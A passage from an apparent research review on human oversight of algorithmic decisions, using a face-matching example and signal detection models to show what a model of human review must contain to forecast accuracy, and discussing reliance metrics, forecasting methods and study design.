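Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, accepts that rigid rules can be unjust and that officials need discretion for complex or novel cases. But he objects that policies assume people can supply the judgement that algorithms lack. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having an official rubber-stamp the algorithm's decisions. The other two kinds rely on officials to know when the algorithm is wrong, and he argues that most of the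 evidence suggests they can't.

Some of Green's examples come from real decisions. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Judges who detain more people than an algorithm recommends may weigh the risk of a crime more heavily, but that can't justify treating defendants with equal scores differently by race. But Green also cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

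Green also argues that human review can weaken accountability. A human signature can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and it lets the agency and the vendor shift the blame to a junior official. He therefore proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, with evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start. If neither people nor a formula can make the algorithm acceptable, the agency shouldn't use it.

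*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a compatible test, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm and counting the risks that human intervention adds. It also allows several people or organisations to share oversight. Someone who audits a fusion rule every week and can switch it off is overseeing it, even if she never decides a case.

### Arrangements that meet both concerns

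The tree partly addresses each concern, because every outcome has at least one person's vote and nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good. So that her private knowledge isn't lost, the first person could tell the tie-breaker facts about the case without revealing her own answer or the AI's. The tie-breaker would then know about the surgery and could still judge the faces for herself.

The agency could also let a fused score decide by default and allow an officer to overturn it, with guidance to do so for facts that neither score reflects. In high-risk uses, the EU's AI Act would require that officers be able to override the score in any situation, so the agency could discourage overrides made for other reasons but not forbid them. It could record the reason for each override and check samples against the truth, separating overrides that stop a traveller from those that let one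 through, because the two have different consequences. If the overrides based on new facts turn out well and the others don't, the agency would have the kind of evidence that Green asks for and could change its guidance or staff training.

Both arrangements are less suitable when the machine lacks most of the relevant facts. A child-welfare worker who has spoken to the family may know more than any score reflects, and a rule that counts her judgment as only one of several could discard the best evidence in the case. Human review makes more sense than combining scores in such cases, provided that the agency has measured whether her overrides improve decisions.

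## What must a model of sequential review contain to predict accuracy?

An agency about to buy face-matching software usually knows how accurate its officers are and how accurate the software is. It can't predict from these two figures how accurate the officers will be when they review the software's decisions. An example with two programs shows that even a trial measuring how often officers take the software's advice may not be enough to predict this.

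### Equal accuracies, unequal results

Suppose an officer judges 1,000 travellers, half with clear photographs and half with blurred ones. Working alone, she judges 95% of the clear photographs and 65% of the blurred ones correctly, or 80% overall. The agency can buy program A or program B, each of which judges 900 of the travellers correctly. All of A's errors are on clear photographs, and all of B's are on blurred ones. Within each half, the programs' errors are unrelated to hers.

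The reviewer answers first and then sees the software's yes or no. When the two answers differ, she changes hers 20% of the time on clear photographs and 80% on blurred ones, regardless of which program she uses.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Software alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Cases where both are wrong | 5 | 35 |
| Software errors that she corrects | 76 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
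| Correct software answers that she spoils | 51 of 900 | 48 of 900 |
| Accuracy after review | 92.5% | 86.5% |

When she reviews A's answers, her decisions are more accurate than A's, but she would do better to copy B's answers than to review them. She behaves the same way in both cases, and the results differ because B makes its errors on the photographs where she is most likely to defer to it.

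The earlier formula for review uses the shares of correct and wrong machine answers that an officer adopts after disagreeing. With program A, she adopts 74% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. With program B, the shares are 71% and 80%. An agency that measured the shares in a trial of A and put them into the formula for B would forecast an accuracy of 91.7%, five percentage points too high. The shares can change when the same officer works with a different program. Real programs make errors on both kinds of photograph, so the difference would usually be smaller.

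A change in the reviewer can have a similar effect. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, model an algorithm that ranks some options and shows a person the top few, from which she picks one. If the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and rank the options independently, showing her two options always gives a better chance of finding the best one than either would have alone. If the algorithm's order influences her own ranking, showing her two options gives a worse chance than either would have alone.

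### The five links

A model that can tell A from B has to follow a case through the whole review.

| Link | Quantity | How to measure it | Error if the model omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases reach the reviewer | The share of positives, and both judges' accuracy at each level of difficulty | Find out the truth about a random sample of the cases sent for review | The forecast describes ordinary cases that she may never see |
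| What the machine shows | How often each message (a flag, a score, a colour) is right | Compare the logged messages with the truth | Weak and strong warnings count the same |
| What evidence she gathers | Her d′ with the message on the screen, and how far her errors overlap with the machine's | Have the same people judge comparable cases with and without the machine | Careless looking passes for trust |
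| How she weighs the two | Her criterion after each message, or how often she switches at each level of confidence | Compare first and final answers in human-first review | The forecast assumes perfect weighing or plain copying |
| What answer she records | How often her official decision departs from her belief | Ask for a private probability beside the decision | Reluctance to override passes for agreement |

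The model must specify which cases the reviewer sees. If the agency sends her only the blurred photographs, her accuracy after review is 93% with program A and 77% with program B. Neither figure can be calculated from the overall 80% and 90%.

The share of positives also affects accuracy, so a forecast should use hit and false alarm rates instead of the percentage correct. These rates may change when positives become rare, because people adjust their criteria, though usually too little.

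*The display.* In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people in Britain judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone. Three other groups saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, shown by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence without a recommendation.

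Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the three groups with recommendations had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group, so they said yes on weaker evidence. The fifth group's criterion was close to the unaided group's. A model could therefore predict accuracy correctly and still get the mix of misses and false alarms wrong.

The paper gives each group one criterion for all its answers, which can't show how far people moved after a yes and how far after a no. Each person also had only ten trials in the test phase. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers also point out, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, that most studies of displayed confidence used an AI that was better than people, so the effect of displaying a weaker AI's confidence was unclear.

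*The evidence.* Checking takes effort, and a reviewer may reasonably skip it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a rule for someone who trusts the AI and wants the best return on her effort. She accepts its advice if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a reviewer gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one, and checking takes effort worth 2 points. She then accepts advice from an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than she is. A long queue makes checking more of a burden, so she defers to the AI more often even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

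But the time people spend on a case is a poor measure of the evidence they gather. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people fact-checked statements while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The estimated accuracy of their own evidence fell noticeably only on statements the AI rated below 25%, where it fell by 2.7 percentage points. A model that treated the drop in time as a drop in d′ would have predicted far too large a loss of accuracy.

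The model must include the weight people give to the machine's evidence and to their own, because they can give a machine too little influence either by distrusting it or by overrating themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 0.8 of its proper weight and their own evidence 1.6 times its proper weight. The radiologists who read chest X-rays in the earlier experiment gave the AI about a quarter of its proper weight and their own reading a little less than its proper weight. Both groups gave their own judgement too much weight relative to the AI's, but they need different remedies. The researchers estimated that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

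A model can mispredict accuracy if it includes only the reviewers' average skill and average switching rate. Suppose two officers are right 70% and 90% of the time alone, and the software is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. One officer switches to the software's answer in 20% of disagreements and the other in 80%. Their average accuracy after review is 82% if the weaker officer switches less often, and 88% if the stronger one does. Average skill and average switching rate are the same in both cases, so the model must also include how skill and switching are related. *Mix and Match* handles such differences by treating reviewers as a mixture of types, each with its own way of using the AI, and inferring the types from limited data.

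*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, includes a reanalysis of the rearrest experiment, in which people gave both a probability and a yes-or-no decision. They did better on the probabilities than on the decisions, and no fixed cut-off turned their probabilities into their decisions. A model that predicts a reviewer's beliefs therefore needs another step to predict her decisions.

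### How the links change over time

An agency can tell its officers how reliable the software is, but they will also learn from experience. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, people learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

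On average, their reports moved about half as far as Bayes' theorem required. But 67% of the reports didn't move at all, and the rest moved about 95% as far as required. People were more likely to revise a report when the outcome surprised them. A model in which everyone learns at half speed would therefore match the average but be wrong about nearly every individual. Biswas and colleagues caution that people who left a report unchanged may have changed their minds slightly and rounded the change away. Looking only at the reports that moved also makes learning look faster than it is.

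Other models let a person's state carry over from one decision to the next. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* uses a Markov model, in which a person's next state depends on her present one. It assumes that reliance depends on feelings such as trust as well as on costs and benefits. *When not to help* (2025) models whether people keep following advice, but it assumes that the advice is always right, so it can't predict how many machine errors people would let through.

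Loss of skill is harder to notice than loss of trust, because good software keeps accuracy high. Suppose years of using the software reduce the officer's d′ in the running example from 2 to 1.5, but she still shifts her criterion by 1.32. Her accuracy with the software falls only from 94.9% to 93.4%, while her accuracy without it falls from 84.1% to 77.3%. To measure this decline before the software breaks down, the agency has to test her regularly without it.

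### Separating how much from when

Many studies count accepting an AI's wrong answer as over-reliance and rejecting a right one as under-reliance. These counts depend on outcomes that the reviewer couldn't know when she decided. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. They compare the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how reliable each tends to be on such cases, and picks one.

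In the example, the officer and program A disagree about 290 travellers, and the officer sides with A on 163 of them. An ideal decision-maker who knew how accurate the officer and A each were on clear and blurred photographs would side with A on all 175 disagreements over blurred photographs and on none over clear ones. The ideal decision-maker would be right about 975 travellers, 50 more than the officer, or about 963 if they could side with A only 163 times, as the officer did. Of the officer's 50 extra errors, 12 therefore come from siding with A too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and 38 come from siding with A on the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*.

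They express both losses as shares of what the ideal decision-maker gains over the better of the human or the AI alone, which is 75 answers here. With program B the ideal decision-maker gains nothing, because B is more likely than the human to be right on both kinds of photograph, so the shares can't be calculated. They met nearly the same problem when they reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's judgements.

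Guo and colleagues found tiny reliance loss and large discrimination loss in an experiment where people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, but telling those people to trust the AI less would have achieved little. In the rearrest data, answering before seeing the algorithm's prediction reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

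The method needs an unaided judgement on every case. It also sets the ideal too high when no two cases are alike, because a rule chosen with hindsight can then pick the right adviser every time. As a result, it attributes to the reviewer errors that nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues used this generous ideal for their main results, then checked their conclusions against a stricter one that groups similar cases.

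*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to how people catch a machine's mistakes. A "positive" is now a wrong output, a hit is catching it, and a false alarm is rejecting a correct output. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias measures how readily she reports an error. The approach extends to unfair outputs, once someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

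This sensitivity also depends on both the officer and the program. By the counts in the first table, the officer detects program A's errors with a d′ of 2.3 and program B's with 0.5. A certificate that she is good at catching software errors could not be relied on once the agency changed its software. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so it should also include true but surprising statements that people should leave alone.

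### Inferring switches that nobody sees

In machine-first review, an officer who agrees with the software may have changed her mind or may have thought so all along. Tejeda and colleagues proposed a model in 2022 that estimates how often each happens. It first uses unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each case's difficulty, and from these the chance that she would have been right alone. It then finds the switching rate that explains her answers with the AI. For cases where the AI is right:

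Chance of a right final answer = chance alone + (1 − chance alone) × switching rate

If people like her get 60% of such cases right alone and 80% when they see a correct AI answer, the switching rate is 50%.

They tested the model on distorted photographs with three versions of an image network, one worse than people, one about as good and one better. Sixty people saw the AI's output from the start, with blocks of unaided trials in between, and 75 others gave their own answer before seeing it. The switching rates inferred for the first group followed the same pattern as those observed in the second. People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the network was better. Their strategies were close to the best available, perhaps because people can easily judge how well they recognise everyday objects and because they got feedback after every trial.

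The model assumes that seeing the AI's answer doesn't change how people look at the photograph. If an officer only glances at the faces because the software has already answered, the model counts her agreement as switching. It would then predict her answers well with this software, but badly if the agency told her to look more carefully. Boidot argues that the model's table of switching rates needs refining to explain some unexpected results, and tests a revised version on the same data and on a second set.

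### Predicting acceptance

Computer scientists have studied the weighing link by trying to predict people's decisions. In 2022, Wang, Lu and Yin published a model that predicts whether a person will accept an AI's recommendation, part of a line of research that borrows from economists' theories of choice under uncertainty. A successor, *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), treats AI assistance as changing the weights a person puts on the facts of the case. It covers machine-first review, human-first review and a display that gives only the AI's explanation. Its model predicted people's decisions better than several rival models, and it found that the AI influenced people with different thinking styles differently. The model treats each decision separately, so it leaves out learning and fatigue.

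A model can predict acceptance well but accuracy badly. The officer's final answer matches program A's in 87% of cases and program B's in 94%, so a model that always predicted "accept" would score well on acceptance. But it would forecast an accuracy of 90% with either program, when the true figures are 92.5% with A and 86.5% with B. The difference depends on whether the officer's few rejections fall on the program's errors or on its correct answers. Researchers should therefore report how well a model predicts rejections when the program is wrong and when it is right, as well as the model's overall score.

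### Skipping the reviewer's mind

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measure one curve, V(*x*), instead of modelling trust, effort or bias. The curve gives the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of *x*. From this curve and the distribution of the AI's probabilities, they calculate how accurate decisions would be under any policy for hiding, rounding or displaying the probabilities and for letting the AI decide some cases alone. Economists call such a curve a *sufficient statistic* because the calculation requires nothing else about people's behaviour.

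The calculation is valid only if accuracy depends on *x* and on nothing else about the message. People must do equally well when the AI assigns a probability of 50% to every case in a group and when the display shows 50% for a mixture of cases to which the AI assigned 0% or 100%. This holds if people's evidence is independent of the AI's once the truth is taken into account, even if people put in less effort when the AI appears confident or give its probability the wrong weight.

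It fails if people and AI share their evidence. In the extreme case, a person who knows exactly what the AI knows would guess on the first group and get every case in the second group right. It also fails between the two programs in the passport example. If each displayed "90% sure" beside every answer, the same officer would be right 92.5% of the time with A and 86.5% with B.

The researchers tested the method in two stages in 2024. In the first, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, against 73.3% for the AI alone. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than they would have by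 following it.

In the second stage, new participants worked under five policies, and the researchers compared the results with forecasts from the first-stage curve.

| Policy | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
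| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy, and the ranking was right wherever the forecasts differed widely. The method was also more accurate than a simpler one that uses people's unaided accuracy on the same statements. For the lowest of the three rounded probabilities, the simpler method forecast 61% and the curve forecast 73%, and people scored 73%. For the highest, the forecasts were 74% and 79%, and people scored 78%.

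Some rows are a weaker test than others. The first policy repeats the first stage, so its 1.2-point miss measures how much results differ between two groups of people two months apart. In the last two rows, the AI decided about half of the cases and its accuracy on those was known beforehand, so any error in forecasting people's accuracy has less effect on the overall prediction.

The largest prediction error came when people worked without the AI, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people, so their evidence was not quite independent of the AI's. Among statements of the same kind, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20. Assessments by two judges of the same face or X-ray are probably more strongly correlated, so the method could do worse there.

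In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used the same curve to forecast results with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time alone. They forecast 83.0% accuracy if people decided every case and could see the model's probabilities, and 86.7% with the best division of labour, in which people would decide 13.9% of cases. Nobody has tested these forecasts on people. The newer model can search the same web pages that people do, which may increase the overlap that the method assumes is absent.

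### The smallest study that would do

To estimate all five links, an agency needs its officers to judge the same pool of cases in three ways: without the software, machine-first and human-first. A computer would rotate the cases among the officers so that none of them sees the same traveller twice. Officers should also rate their confidence in each answer.

Comparing the officers' unaided answers with the software's scores and the truth gives the accuracy of the officers and of the software, and the correlation between their errors, at each level of difficulty. The first and final answers in human-first review give the switching rates. Comparing the final answers in human-first and machine-first review measures the effect of order. If d′ is lower in machine-first review, officers may be looking less carefully or deferring at random, and viewing times or eye-tracking could help to tell which.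 A few officers should also judge some cases twice without the software, because people change some answers even when they don't see its scores.

The number of software errors limits what the study can measure. Suppose 50 officers each judge 100 cases in each of the three ways, with software that is right 93.3% of the time. In human-first review, the software would be wrong in about 335 cases, and the officers' first answers would be right in about 280 of those if human and software errors are independent. That is enough to estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often officers adopt wrong advice, or to within about eight points for clear and blurred photographs separately. The real margins would be wider, because answers from the same officer, or about the same face, tend to be alike.

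Adding errors would make the study cheaper but lead officers to distrust the software. A safer design keeps the error rate realistic and draws from a large pool, say 1,500 pairs with 100 software errors, so that the result doesn't depend on a handful of odd photographs. The share of impostors should also be realistic, or the agency should test how the rates change as that share varies.

Each officer would then review only about seven software errors in each arrangement. If she catches all seven, the formula for d′ gives infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, so seven out of seven becomes 7.5 out of 8, or 94%. It also recommends estimating sensitivity over several tests.

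All this takes much more work than checking that the software has an override button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the same dilemma for the EU's AI Act, between simple checklists that may be ineffective and experiments that take a lot of resources.

### Whether the numbers carry over

If the agency replaced program A with program B, the officer's skill on clear and blurred photographs would stay the same. In the example, her switching rates for each kind of photograph would also stay the same, so the agency could use both to correctly forecast an accuracy of 86.5% before any officer had used B. The only new data it would need is B's answers on the old test cases. In practice, her switching rates would probably change as she learned how good B was, so the forecast would be most accurate for her first weeks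 with it.

Applying numbers from one task to another is riskier. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the right kind of AI support depends on the task and on the evidence people have for checking the output. An officer can look at a face again but can't easily check a forecast of reoffending.

New groups of reviewers use different weights, as the fact-checkers and radiologists did. Differences within a group may matter less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky could predict from comprehension questions, effort and early answers which participants would do better with the AI, but adapting the policy to each type would have added little accuracy. We also can't assume that experts are immune to bias. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion. The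 participants were laypeople, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

### Testing a forecast

A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of past decisions, so the agency should test it by writing down a forecast first and then comparing that forecast with decisions not used to fit the model. Holding back some answers by the same officers about the same faces is an easy test, because the fitted model already includes estimates of those officers' skill and those faces' difficulty. New officers and new faces make a harder test, and a new version of the software makes an even harder one.

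The agency should also check whether the model predicts accuracy better than forecasts that need no model, such as the software's accuracy alone or the officers' accuracy in the previous trial. It should compare predicted and actual hit rates, false alarm rates and the share of software errors that officers corrected, because a model that predicts too many misses and too few false alarms can still get overall accuracy right.

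The best way to test the two models is with a program for which their forecasts differ clearly. For program A, the formula for review gives 91.7% and the model that separates clear photographs from blurred ones gives 92.5%, so a small trial could hardly distinguish them. For program B, the formula still forecasts 91.7% if it uses A's adoption shares, while the other model forecasts 86.5%. A few weeks of review with B, on travellers whose identity the agency can establish, would show which model is right.
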